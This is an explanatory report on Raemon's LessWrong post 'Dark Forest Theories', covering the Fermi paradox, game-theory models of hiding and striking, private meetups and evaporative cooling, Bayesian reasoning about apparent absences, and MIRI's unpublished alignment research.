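# Raemon's "Dark Forest Theories": when a missing project may be hidden on purpose

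## Silent aliens and the argument of the 2023 post

*Dark Forest Theories* is a short 2023 post by Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk where he is on the staff. It is about a common situation in which someone is puzzled to see nobody doing an obviously good thing and concludes that nobody is doing it. Raemon suggests that people may instead be doing it out of sight, or may have considered it and had grounds to leave it alone. He took the name from a science-fiction explanation of why we see no aliens. His claim is much weaker than "visibility invites attack", which is how readers who know that explanation tend to sum up the post. The difference is easiest to see by starting with the astronomy.

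### The silence and Liu's answer

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it over lunch in 1950. Andrews (2025), in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, explains that the solar system is 4.6 billion years old and the universe 13.8 billion, so older societies have had ample time to spread between the stars. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes that if technological civilizations have been common in the galaxy's history, it is odd that life on Earth could evolve for billions of years without obvious interference.

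The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin named one answer in *The Dark Forest* (2008). The dark forest hypothesis is that civilizations stay silent because any that reveals itself risks destruction by a stronger one. The argument begins in the novel's opening pages, published in English as *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu, 2015). There an astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, urges a younger sociologist, Luo Ji, to found "cosmic sociology" on two axioms. The first is that survival is every civilization's primary need, and the second is that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She says he will also need two concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either.

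Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* explains the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion. The chain of suspicion begins when one civilization learns of another and has to judge whether it means well, despite vast distances and probably very different biologies. A wrong guess may be fatal. The other civilization faces the same problem, so each must also worry about how the other judges it. The technological explosion means that even the stronger civilization isn't safe, because a weak one may leap ahead in a short time. Luo Ji eventually concludes that every civilization is an armed hunter in a dark forest who must shoot whatever he finds.

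Before Liu, David Brin described "deadly probes" in a 1983 survey of explanations for the silence, and Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski based their novel *The Killing Star* (1995) on the argument that one should strike first because the other side will reason the same way. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, separates two ideas that get confused because they share imagery. Smith finds it sensible to imagine everyone hiding from a few killers, as Brin's generation did, but not to make killing the rational policy for everyone, as Liu did.

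### What silence needs, and what striking needs

Raemon's own summary of the alien argument is mostly about hiding. There may be friendly civilizations worth meeting, he writes, but the gain from finding them is smaller than the loss from meeting a hostile one. As a condition, a civilization should stay silent when

*chance of a hostile listener × loss > chance of a friendly listener × gain*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hostile listener has probability 0.01 and would do 1,000 units of harm, while a friendly listener has probability 0.9 and would bring 10 units of benefit. The expected loss from speaking is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Silence is better, even though a friendly listener is 90 times as likely as a hostile one, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain. The margin is narrow, however. If the chance of a hostile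 listener were halved, the expected loss would fall to 5 and speaking would be better. Raemon adds that power does not exempt a civilization from this reasoning, since even an old one cannot be sure that it is the oldest.

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, gives a fuller version, with proofs that a computer has checked. Staying quiet does not guarantee safety, and broadcasting does not guarantee discovery, so Ou compares the two risks. Hiding is better exactly when

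(λ<sub>R</sub> − λ<sub>H</sub>) × (ρ<sub>D</sub> − ρ<sub>0</sub>) × M > B + C

Here λ<sub>R</sub> and λ<sub>H</sub> are the chances of detection for a civilization that reveals itself and for one that hides. The chances of extinction are ρ<sub>D</sub> once detected and ρ<sub>0</sub> while undetected. M is the loss from extinction, B the benefit of public contact and C the burden of hiding. Suppose, again for illustration, that broadcasting raises the chance of detection by 0.5, detection raises the chance of extinction by 0.02, and M is 1,000. The left side is then 10, and silence is the better choice as long as B + C is less than 10.

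Nothing in this argument gives a civilization a reason to attack. That requires a different game, which DirectedEvolution, a commenter on Raemon's post, sketched as a payoff matrix. In it, "cooperate" means leaving the other side alone and "defect" means attacking it.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | A finite gain for both | Ruin for you; the other gains at least as much as from cooperation |
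| **You defect** | Ruin for the other; you gain at least as much as from cooperation | Ruin for one player, with 50% probability |

Attacking is never the worse choice in this matrix. It leads to an outcome at least as good as peace does against a peaceful neighbour, and it replaces certain ruin with a risk of ruin against an attacker. Two civilizations that would both prefer peace therefore end up attacking each other.

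The result depends on attacks that do not miss. Ou lets a strike succeed with probability q and assumes that a failed strike reveals the attacker to a return shot with the same chance of success. If the other side strikes with probability r, the expected loss is r × q × M from waiting and (1 − q) × q × M + K from striking, where K is the resources the attack uses. Striking first is better only when r is greater than 1 − q + K/(qM). If K is negligible, a 10% chance of being attacked is about enough to justify striking first when strikes work nine times in ten, but that chance has to exceed 70% when they work three times in ten. Ou also shows that Liu's two axioms alone cannot yield the dark forest, because peace can hold if there are verifiable intentions, enforceable treaties, strong defences or quick communication. Ou's formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter.

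In a simulation by Ou, most civilizations came to hide, but few struck others on sight. Ou simulated a hundred civilizations, a tenth of them hostile, with strikes that succeeded 70% of the time. In all twelve runs, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5%, and the share of non-hostile civilizations that struck on sight fell to at most 2%. Most of their potential targets had never noticed them, so striking exposed them and made them little safer. In a second simulation, civilizations grew at different rates and strong ones gave up very little by striking. There, non-hostile civilizations attacked 68% of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1% of their equals.

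The case for striking also assumes that the attacker knows who else is out there. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision, finds that ten fix the list of players in advance, and drops that assumption. If a neighbour is certain to attack in every later round, striking it gives an expected 2.63 rounds of survival over a three-round horizon, against 1.91 for doing nothing. That advantage is sure to hold only if the attacker puts the chance that some unseen party acts at 44.5% or less, and with two hundred later rounds the limit drops to 3.9%. Above the limit, some consistent belief about the unseen parties favours another course. Dam recommends no course in general, but "destroy on sight" is a much more fragile conclusion than "keep quiet".

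### Objections to the alien version

Hiding may not be possible, because a civilization has to use energy to do anything, and that use is detectable. In the comments on *Dark Forest Theories*, one reader argued that the more mass and energy a civilization diverts from stars and planets, the easier it is to detect, so it can hide only by staying tiny. Another suggested that a civilization could hide fifty kilometres under the surface of a rocky planet, or on very cold computers in the Oort Cloud, the distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system. The first reader answered that advanced searchers might find those too, and that a civilization that hides successfully has in any case settled for one planet while another takes the galaxy.

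Expansion is also a problem for the hunters. One commenter estimated that a civilization that spreads openly could hold thousands of star systems within a few thousand years. Hiders who stay at home can't learn of this until light from the expansion reaches them. To stop every such expansion in time, every habitable planet would need an older, armed and watchful hider within about a thousand light years. Another commenter replied that a civilization can hide while expanding if it expands quietly. That may be possible, but it would then have to conceal many more worlds.

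Smith objects that strong hunters would not wait for a signal. Space is mostly transparent, so anyone able to destroy a distant planet could presumably inspect the stars one by one with a large telescope or probes. The commenter who doubted that hiding was possible said self-replicating probes could cover the galaxy in a few million years and would have reached Earth before humans evolved. Karim Jebari, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, made a similar point to Andrews, that if many civilizations could destroy us, someone has to explain why none has.

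*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that an explanation based on how civilizations behave must hold for almost every civilization, because if 99% of them destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the puzzle nearly intact. Universal hiding has the same weakness. Humans, the only technological species we know of, have not tried to hide, and in 1974 they beamed a description of themselves at a star cluster.

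Defenders have a good reply to this last objection. If loud civilizations are destroyed, only those that hide survive to be counted, so the theory doesn't require every civilization to have chosen silence. This is a selection effect, meaning that what is visible is not a fair sample of what exists. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against the theory, since radio is barely more than a century old and an attack needs time to travel back. It rules out only very hostile listeners within about 50 light years who can pick up faint early transmissions. But the reply requires hunters who reliably catch loud civilizations, and hunters that capable should have spotted Earth by telescope long ago.

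So the hypothesis looks weak as astronomy, and there are less dramatic explanations for the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* accounts properly for scientific uncertainty and finds a substantial probability that we are alone. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* favours either the rarity of civilizations or the "zoo hypothesis", on which others exist but deliberately stay out of our sight and leave our region in its natural state. The zoo hypothesis is interesting here because it has civilizations hiding even though nobody is hunting them.

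### What Raemon argues

Raemon's post was up by the end of May 2023, when other posts on the forum began linking to it. He says early on that fear of attack is a possible explanation for aliens' silence, "though not necessarily correct". Whether or not it fits aliens, he has found the frame useful for people who ask "why is nobody doing X?"

X may exist but be hidden, often on purpose. The rest of this report calls this the dark forest model: you do not see X because the people who make it have an interest in hiding it from you. Or X may not exist because people who considered it judged it harmful or unworkable. In that case nobody is hiding anything, but Raemon takes the absence as evidence that the asker has missed something important. He gives four human examples. He thinks that good group houses, good meetups and efforts to persuade AI companies to change all exist in private, and that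 people held back from building a mass movement about AI.

Someone who suspects that X is hidden should look for a way in through people likely to know about it, while someone who suspects that X is absent for a reason has to find the reason and judge whether it is sound. People who decline to do something can be wrong.

Raemon qualifies this argument. He does not deny that someone could run a good public meetup, talk successfully to an AI company, or find a neglected way of reaching the public. He suggests only that there may be difficulties a newcomer has not seen. He concedes that the threat of cosmic destruction is "pretty overkill" for some of his cases, and he offers the idea only as a model to carry around and try out.

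In the comments, DirectedEvolution remarked that decisions about private events look nothing like the payoff matrix. Raemon agreed, writing that the matrix was a reasonable account of the original situation but not what he meant. He had first used the phrase half as a joke, then found that "dark" suited a place where you don't know who is out there, even "without the galactic omnicidal premise". The part of the metaphor he kept was the observer's inference from "I see no X" to "the makers of X may prefer that I don't".

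Hiding still makes sense when the expected loss from being found exceeds the expected gain. Being found does far less harm in ordinary social life than among aliens, but unwelcome finders can be common, whereas hostile aliens may be rare. Suppose that half the strangers who answer an open invitation would reduce the host's enjoyment by 8 units, and one in ten would increase it by 20. The expected loss per stranger is 4 and the expected gain is 2, so the host keeps the invitation private, even though nobody has attacked anyone. One commenter suggested a similar correction to Raemon's wording, saying that X is usually hiding from a crowd of unknown people with varied abilities and motives, and might be quite glad to meet you in particular.

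Hearing nothing about X is weaker evidence against its existence if X would be kept private. Suppose you begin with even odds that X exists. If X would be public, and you would have heard of it nine times in ten, hearing nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If X would be private, and you would have heard of it only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to about 47%. The dark forest model can stop you from treating silence as strong evidence of absence, but it gives you no new evidence that X exists.

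Readers did not always observe that limit. One suggested that work against totalitarianism might look neglected only because rich and powerful people had spent decades fighting it through underground networks. The same discussion soon turned to invisible geniuses, and included an admission that theories about them are unfalsifiable. Another reader worried about a habit of assuming an invisible dragon in every blank spot on the map, but Raemon's account of what he wanted people to do reassured them. He wrote that asking aloud why something isn't happening is generally fine, at least for the examples in his post. He was warning against firmly believing that nobody is doing it and everyone must be blind, and then boldly charging ahead.

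That reader then argued that if shouting is safe, "dark forest" is a poor name, and DirectedEvolution's alternative, "faerie forest", might be better. A faerie forest seems empty but contains a whole private society, which you enter by seeking it out or by luck. This image fits Raemon's cases better than a dark forest does.

### Earlier borrowings of the metaphor

Others had applied Liu's dark forest to human affairs before Raemon did, with varying degrees of danger. Strickler's *The dark forest theory of the internet*, an essay he sent to about 500 newsletter readers in May 2019, described people leaving the public web because of advertising, tracking, trolling and hype. They were moving to newsletters, podcasts, private groups and invite-only message boards, where search engines do not index what they say and they know who is listening. The predators in this account mostly threaten reputation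 and peace of mind. Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, had made the same retreat and was uneasy about it. He argued that the large platforms would remain influential and that people who left would cede that influence to those who stayed, which might make the public web as dangerous as the people leaving feared.

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum is a human setting in which the strong version holds. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) describes an attempt to rescue about $12,000 in tokens that someone had sent by mistake to a contract, a program that runs on the network. Anyone who called a certain function of that contract could take the money, and for about eight hours nobody noticed. Trying to take it was dangerous because a transaction waits in a public pool before the network confirms it. Bots watch the pool for anything profitable,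 copy it, put in their own addresses and get their copy processed first.

Paradigm, the investment firm where both authors worked, published the rescuers' account on its site. The rescuers tried to disguise the call by splitting it into two transactions that would do nothing suspicious unless both ran. They planned to land both in the same block, the batch that the network confirms together, but an intermediary service kept rejecting the second. Under time pressure they let the second transaction slip to a later block, and someone swept the funds within seconds of its becoming visible. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, by Torres, Camino and State, also reports attackers who continuously monitor the pool to get ahead of other people's transactions.

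Ethereum is a much closer match to Liu's novel than anything in Raemon's post because its bots search constantly, attack at almost no cost, and leave the victim no useful way to retaliate. Few people who keep a dinner or a negotiation private face attackers like these.

In *against the dark forest* (2024), Erin Kissane, a writer on social technology, objected to the metaphor's effect on the people who use it. She argued that analogies shape what people build, and that one drawn from Liu's fiction makes retreat look like the only real option. In her view, it also makes the owners of the big platforms seem like shadowy monsters, when they are people running companies that the public could regulate, rebuild or replace. She added that retreat suits those who already have money, standing and connections, while people without them still need somewhere public to find readers, work and each other.

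Kissane was writing about the internet, not about Raemon, who had taken the monsters out of the metaphor. But readers may remember the name and forget his qualifications. One reader thanked Raemon for putting into words their vague worries about starting an "AI Risk Club" at a local college. The reader had decided it was probably better, for now, to talk privately with students who were already interested.

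## Group houses and private meetups

A group house is a home that unrelated adults share, often because they want to live among like-minded people. In *Dark Forest Theories*, Raemon recalls a newcomer to his local community who complained that nobody was building group houses that really help people thrive, and who planned to build one and invite people to it. Raemon answered that plenty of people were already doing this, but they ran their houses as private institutions for the residents' benefit. Such a house works by keeping a closed boundary so that the people inside can come to trust one another.

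The newcomer had the facts wrong, but the plan may still have been good. A full house doesn't help someone who needs a room, so a town with many good houses can still need another. If the new house succeeded, its residents would probably close it to outsiders too, and the next newcomer would make the same complaint.

Raemon's other social example is the meetup, a regular gathering for people who share an interest. He suggested that people may find no good meetups because the good ones are private. The public ones then attract people who got no private invitation "because they were kinda annoying", and anyone who might have improved the public ones doesn't stay. He didn't think this happened everywhere, and among rationalists, as many LessWrong readers call themselves, he thought it was more common in Berkeley than in other cities. He saw something similar in dance communities, where the keenest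 dancers go to private parties, but the public classes there are well supported.

### Why good groups are hard to find

Keeping a group house closed to outsiders protects trust, because people who share a kitchen and bills and put up with each other's bad moods need to know who will be living there next month. They gain little from publicity, since the house exists for the people already in it.

Raemon says hosts also often leave a meetup unadvertised so that strangers can't find it, which spares people an awkward conversation about why a particular stranger isn't welcome. To the hosts, a private meetup just feels like having friends over.

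One commenter on *Dark Forest Theories* thought that people discussing this problem are too quick to use sexual harassment as the example. A group that agrees some behaviour is wrong can act on it, even if doing so is unpleasant. Acting is much harder when members disagree, or when they agree but nobody wants to say so. The commenter's examples included a person's appearance, harmless social awkwardness, constant requests for basic explanations, and political opinions that everyone is tired of hearing. Hosts may therefore be unwilling to tell outsiders the real reason a group is closed.

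Another commenter argued that a group that strangers can find soon faces demands for explicit rules that apply equally to everybody, and that this rules out some good arrangements. LessWrong had struggled to moderate two users who each had great strengths and great faults. A commenter called Viliam gave the example of a group that may sensibly turn away a newcomer who is less annoying than its worst member, because it can cope with one annoying person but not with two. Any rule about conduct strict enough to exclude the newcomer would also expel the member, but friends who choose their own guests don't have to justify treating the two differently.

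Good houses would be hard to find even if nobody wanted privacy, because they rarely have vacancies to advertise. Suppose a town has 20 good houses and 10 bad ones. Each good house loses one resident every three years, and each bad house loses two a year. If every house advertises every vacancy, the good houses post about 7 advertisements a year and the bad ones post 20. About three quarters of the advertisements then come from bad houses, although two thirds of the houses are good.

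One reader extended this selection effect to jobs, publishing and dating, arguing that the people and organisations others keep rejecting stay on the market longest. Another replied that people of any quality leave when they find a good match, and that many still looking have outgrown an earlier one. Weak candidates also give up, and weak firms go bankrupt. The first reader conceded that the rule has exceptions, but said their own bad jobs had mostly come from printed announcements and their good ones through people they knew. That is one person's experience, but the mechanism is plausible wherever good matches last longer than bad ones.

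The shortage of vacancies doesn't strictly fit the dark forest model, because the residents may have no interest in hiding the house. Someone who can't get a room for this reason may only need to ask residents to mention the next vacancy, rather than earn their trust as they would with a group closed to outsiders.

### Evaporative cooling

Raemon explains poor public meetups with "evaporative cooling", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, used in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier that only unusually fast atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes carries away more than the average energy, so the remaining cloud is colder. Yudkowsky used this to explain why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The most sceptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first.

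Raemon applies the idea to how good a group's company is. Suppose a meetup has five members, rated 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each leaves once the average is 3 or more below their own rating. The average starts at 6, so the member rated 10 leaves. That lowers the average to 5, which makes the member rated 8 leave too. The average is now 4, and nobody else leaves, because the member rated 6 is only 2 above it. The average has fallen by a third, although nobody behaved any worse.

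The result depends heavily on how patient people are. If members left only when the gap reached 4, the meetup would lose the 10 but keep the 8, and the average would settle at 5. If they left when the gap reached 2, the 10 and the 8 would leave immediately, the 6 would follow, and the average would settle at 3.

Viliam described a slower decline, in which a group keeps admitting people slightly below its average. Each one lowers the standard for the next, and turning such a person away feels much worse than expelling someone obviously bad. Another commenter, MY Zuo, thought a few dozen newcomers would be enough to drive out the original members. That estimate is about right if the group stays the same size. If a group of ten repeatedly replaces a typical member with someone one point below its average, the average falls by 0.1 each time, or 3 points after thirty replacements. If nobody leaves,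 thirty such newcomers lower the average by about 1.35 points.

Groups that teach their members need not decline. One commenter pointed out that a university admits students below its average every year and loses its best ones to graduation, yet its standard can hold steady or rise. Suppose a university has four year groups rated 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each year the top group graduates, the others improve by 2 points, and a new group rated 2 arrives, the average stays at 5, even though every newcomer starts 3 points below it. The commenter also predicted that groups that praise personal progress would improve faster and attract better recruits, but offered this as an empirical claim and gave no data. A dance class or a study group could plausibly work like the university. A meetup that exists mainly for conversation has a harder time, unless regulars make an effort with newcomers.

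The same discussion questioned whether average quality is the right thing to protect. If only the average mattered, the best policy would be to expel everyone except the best member. But members also benefit from having more people to talk to, so a below-average newcomer can leave everyone better off if their contribution outweighs the trouble of including them.

Private groups face their own danger, described in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Yudkowsky advised waiting to eject a dissenter until well after it seems justified, because once the outliers are gone, the group's position shifts and somebody else becomes the oddball. He accepted that a conversation has to exclude trolls, and that a technical mailing list may have to exclude kindly but uninformed people. Still, a host who invites only congenial guests may keep the company good but lose the people who would have disagreed.

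### Ordinary reasons and the faerie forest

DirectedEvolution, whose experience came mostly from arts and alternative communities in Seattle, doubted that a dark forest was needed to explain any of this. Groups mostly break up because organisers get tired, people move away, the rent rises, priorities change or a funder pulls out. Sometimes members come to prefer the friendships they have built to even a good meetup. Groups that last do so because their members would rather spend time with each other than get to know outsiders, and avoiding aggressive rivals has little to do with it.

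Raemon replied that the friendships were an example of what he meant. People don't advertise small gatherings for their friends, and a stranger can usually only infer that they happen. He agreed that rival meetups were not the threat, and said that hosts were avoiding "random individuals". He also partly blamed the decline of public meetups on tiredness, since the most driven organisers get sick of running things for newcomers and their replacements may not share their vision.

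That leaves little disagreement about the facts, because neither of them thinks anyone is hunting the hosts. They disagree about whether not telling strangers about a dinner counts as hiding it. Raemon's broad use of the word fits the stranger's point of view, but it makes the model apply to almost every friendship, since friends hold events that strangers don't hear about. The model also doesn't cover most of DirectedEvolution's list. A meetup that closed when the rent went up isn't hidden, so a newcomer would waste their time looking for it.

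DirectedEvolution also thought the metaphor was too paranoid about strangers. Newcomers at parties often already act as if they were in a dark forest, expecting ridicule or assuming that anyone who ends up at a public event must be annoying. DirectedEvolution thought most of them were interesting people who were a bit anxious and waiting for someone else to speak first, and that public gatherings feel bad mainly because starting a conversation is awkward. If so, Raemon's account of who goes to public meetups is too harsh, and a newcomer who believes it may leave before learning otherwise.

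DirectedEvolution preferred the image of a "faerie forest", where privacy still matters. Groups rely on reputation and personal connections to avoid behaviour that would be hard to police, and to attract virtues that are hard to define. But the image suggests that a visitor should get to know people and accept that an introduction may lead somewhere unexpected, rather than keep quiet as a sensible visitor would in Liu's forest.

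### Telling hidden from nonexistent

*Dark Forest Theories* offers no test a newcomer could use to tell whether an area that seems to have no good meetup has a private one. A reviewer who helps run rationalist meetups wrote that the idea had changed how they approach the work. When an area has oddly few meetups, they sometimes find that meetups exist but are less public, and that nobody has told "the more frustrating quarter of the local community". The reviewer asked for follow-up work on how to distinguish these areas from those that really have no meetups. They didn't say how many of their searches found nothing, so their experience can't show how often a gap conceals a private group.

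Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what silence can and cannot do. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *a* is the chance that you would have seen a good meetup advertised, supposing there is one, then

*odds after seeing none = odds before × (1 − a)*

Suppose you are 60% confident that your town has a good meetup, which is odds of 1.5. If such groups advertise 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9) and you would notice, seeing no advertisement multiplies the odds by 1 − *a*, which lowers them to 0.15, or a probability of 13%. If they advertise only 30% of the time, the odds fall to 1.05, or 51%. Silence alone never raises the probability, because 1 − *a* can't be more than 1.

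A second clue can raise the probability that your town has a good private meetup. If evaporative cooling is real, poor public meetups should be more common where a good private one has drawn people away. Suppose poor public meetups are found in 80% of towns with a good private meetup and 40% of towns without one. Finding them in your town then doubles the odds of a good private meetup from 1.05 to 2.1, which raises the probability from 51% to 68%.

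The strength of this clue depends on how much more common poor public meetups are in towns with a private meetup than in towns without one. If 60% of towns without a private meetup also have poor public ones, the probability that a private one exists rises only to 58%. If DirectedEvolution is right that gatherings of strangers are awkward everywhere, poor public meetups may be equally common in both kinds of town, which would make the clue worthless. Nobody in the discussion had figures on this.

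Asking people is usually a better test. Suppose you think there is a 68% chance that a private meetup exists, and you ask five well-connected locals, each of whom would independently have a 40% chance of telling you about it if it did. If all five say they know of none, the probability falls to about 14%. But their answers may not be independent. If all five have noticed that you are difficult company at parties, they may all keep quiet for that reason, and you would learn very little from their answers. The reviewer's "frustrating quarter" would get exactly this result.

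One commenter recommended asking such questions privately and quietly, since pointing out an apparent gap can sometimes be like shouting in the forest. This prompted Raemon to say that asking out loud is fine in cases like his. Asking first takes little effort, and it guards against both acting on a false belief that no meetup exists and believing in a private meetup that nobody has ever held.

### *Social Dark Matter* and the LessWrong review

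Later in 2023 Duncan Sabien published a much longer LessWrong essay on a related idea, *Social Dark Matter*. The title refers to anything that seems rare because people have strong incentives to hide it from each other. Sabien's "law of prevalence" holds that such things will be many times more common than they appear. One example is left-handedness, which rose from 3% to 12% of the population as punishment for it eased.

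That example also shows that something can be partly hidden and partly absent. Punishment made some left-handed people conceal their preference, but it also made children write with their right hands, so some of the missing left-handed writing never happened.

Sabien's essay contains something close to the method the reviewer wanted. Sabien argued with a colleague about how common a certain hidden trait was. The colleague put it well below one person in a thousand, because people often confided in them and nobody had ever confessed to this. Sabien made eight separate estimates, several very crude, and all came out at roughly 0.5% to 5%. Several people with the trait had also confessed it to Sabien, including some who were close to the colleague and had chosen to keep it from them.

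Several rough estimates that agree are better evidence than any one of them, provided they don't share the same error. Someone looking for private meetups could likewise compare the number of interested people in a town, the number of meetups in similar towns, and what former organisers remember. They could also learn from the colleague's mistake. The colleague took a lack of confessions as evidence about the world, but people decide whom to tell, so it partly depended on whether they were willing to confess to the colleague.

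By the arithmetic, a lack of observations can't on its own raise the probability that a hidden thing exists, though Sabien suggests it can. The essay's best support for this claim is additional evidence, such as seeing people punished for disclosure or catching a few people hiding something. That evidence can raise the probability, as poor public meetups might.

The law of prevalence applies only partly to Raemon's cases. Sabien writes mostly about traits that could make people lose their jobs, families or safety, while the host of a private meetup wants to avoid an awkward conversation. When people have less reason to hide, a large hidden population is less likely. Hidden things can also be unevenly spread. One commenter on *Social Dark Matter* objected that even if 1% of the population has some trait, not everyone necessarily knows somebody who has it. Good private meetups may likewise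 be common in Berkeley even if your town has none.

Another of Sabien's readers asked how anyone could become justifiably confident that a hidden thing does not exist. The reader was fairly sure that none of their friends were shapeshifting lizardmen, but saw that a lizardman would have no reason to trust a promise of secrecy. In reply, someone suggested first understanding why a person would want to hide, since people confide more readily in those who understand their reasons. A different commenter had no general method but pointed out that a group of friends differs greatly from society at large, because hidden people are likely to cluster in some groups and be missing from others.

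LessWrong users voted on both essays in the site's annual review, which selects posts that have held up over time. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) reports that users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and that 408 people voted. It ranks Sabien's essay fourth and Raemon's post 106th, outside the fifty that the site chose to display.

The meetup organiser had wanted *Dark Forest Theories* among those fifty, and called Sabien's essay more thorough and Raemon's more concise. Another reviewer used the concept several times a year, though not under the name "Dark Forest", and wasn't sure how much of that came from the post. *Focus on the places where you feel shocked everyone's dropping the ball* came second in the vote, and its title recommends starting from the feeling that Raemon wanted people to check.

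## Private persuasion and unpublished research in AI safety

In AI safety, newcomers may be unable to see a negotiation or a research result. In *Dark Forest Theories*, Raemon imagines someone asking why no one is talking to AI companies to get them to change their ways. He answers that people are doing so, but that it takes trust and an understanding of how the company already sees things. Companies are likely to stop listening to anyone who tells them they are terrible.

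That would explain why the talks are quiet, but it doesn't show that they work. Raemon names no company that changed course because of such talks. People who promise a company confidentiality usually can't publish evidence that it listened to them, so outsiders have trouble telling a successful private effort from a failed one.

An October 2023 Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described close ties between leading AI companies and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which its spokesperson said was for safety work, and one of its senior staff was among Anthropic's four board members. People in such positions can certainly talk to the companies, but it is much harder to establish whether they changed what the companies did.

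In July 2025 Raemon used his own post to explain another apparent gap. A LessWrong reader had complained that the forum was full of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but had little on strategies with more leverage, such as recruiting ten other people or acquiring money and power. Raemon replied that people had tried such strategies many times, mostly by running organisations rather than writing posts. He said most of the discussion happened out of sight because it needed a lot of context and gained little from including "randos".

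He also gave explanations that didn't involve hiding. Many early conversations had turned into professional organisations, and some people had turned against the focus on power after it caused serious problems. Even successful recruitment would fill the forum with research posts, since the recruits would be doing research. Other readers pointed out that some of the supposedly missing discussion was public. Much of it was on a different forum, and the most popular post LessWrong was featuring at the time was about political strategy.

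Raemon's examples of past influence were discouraging. As far as he could tell, getting Elon Musk involved in 2014 had contributed to the creation of OpenAI, which he considered very bad for the world. Another commenter thought that publicity about alignment had attracted powerful people who misunderstood the problem, and that recruiting promising people quietly, one by one, might have worked better. The commenter was unsure, because that publicity might still lay the foundation for an international ban.

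### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is a more informative case because outsiders eventually learned how its hidden work turned out. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Several of Soares's reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held intuitions about electromagnetism that Faraday couldn't formalise. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce Faraday's ideas to a few equations. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in private, where they could have an idea first and worry later about whether it was safe to share.

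The danger was that alignment research might also advance capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Soares said MIRI's ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to keep track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. He thought it was very hard to predict what a given insight would lead to.

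A researcher deciding whether to publish, like a civilization deciding whether to broadcast, has to compare the expected gain with the expected loss. If publishing would bring safety research 6 units of benefit, and advancing dangerous capabilities would do 100 units of harm, publishing is worthwhile at a 5% chance of that harm but not at 7%. Hardly anyone can estimate such a chance that precisely. Waiting keeps both options open, but Soares acknowledged that it leaves others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

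MIRI was therefore hiding its results on purpose, as in the dark forest model. It did so because it worried about what other AI researchers might build with them, not because it expected an attack.

Outsiders could still learn quite a lot. MIRI said it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and direct. Gradient descent is the method of repeated small corrections behind modern machine learning. MIRI also said that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell and wanted to hire engineers. Soares reported solving the original version of a problem from MIRI's public research agenda. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but until then readers could not check the result.

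They had even less evidence for judging whether the whole programme was working. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported that it had "continued apace". By December 2019 MIRI still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

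Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since public research fails too, and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most alignment proposals that others had published. But MIRI had expected to lose useful feedback because of the policy, and an outsider might have spotted a flaw sooner. Outsiders who later had a similar idea could learn that MIRI had tried something like it, but they couldn't learn enough to see where it went wrong.

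MIRI had also expected secrecy to make fundraising harder. But in 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors, and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. Donors apparently trust an organisation with an established reputation enough to fund research it keeps secret, but they probably wouldn't do the same for a newcomer with an unpublished idea.

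A hidden project can exist and still fail, which matters to anyone deciding whether to start a similar one. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that somebody is secretly working on a problem, and a 15% chance that such an effort would succeed. The chance that a secret project will solve the problem is then 0.7 × 0.15, or about 10%. Even if you learned that the project existed, the chance would rise only to 15%. Knowing that a project exists is a good reason to contact the people involved, but not to assume that they will solve the problem.

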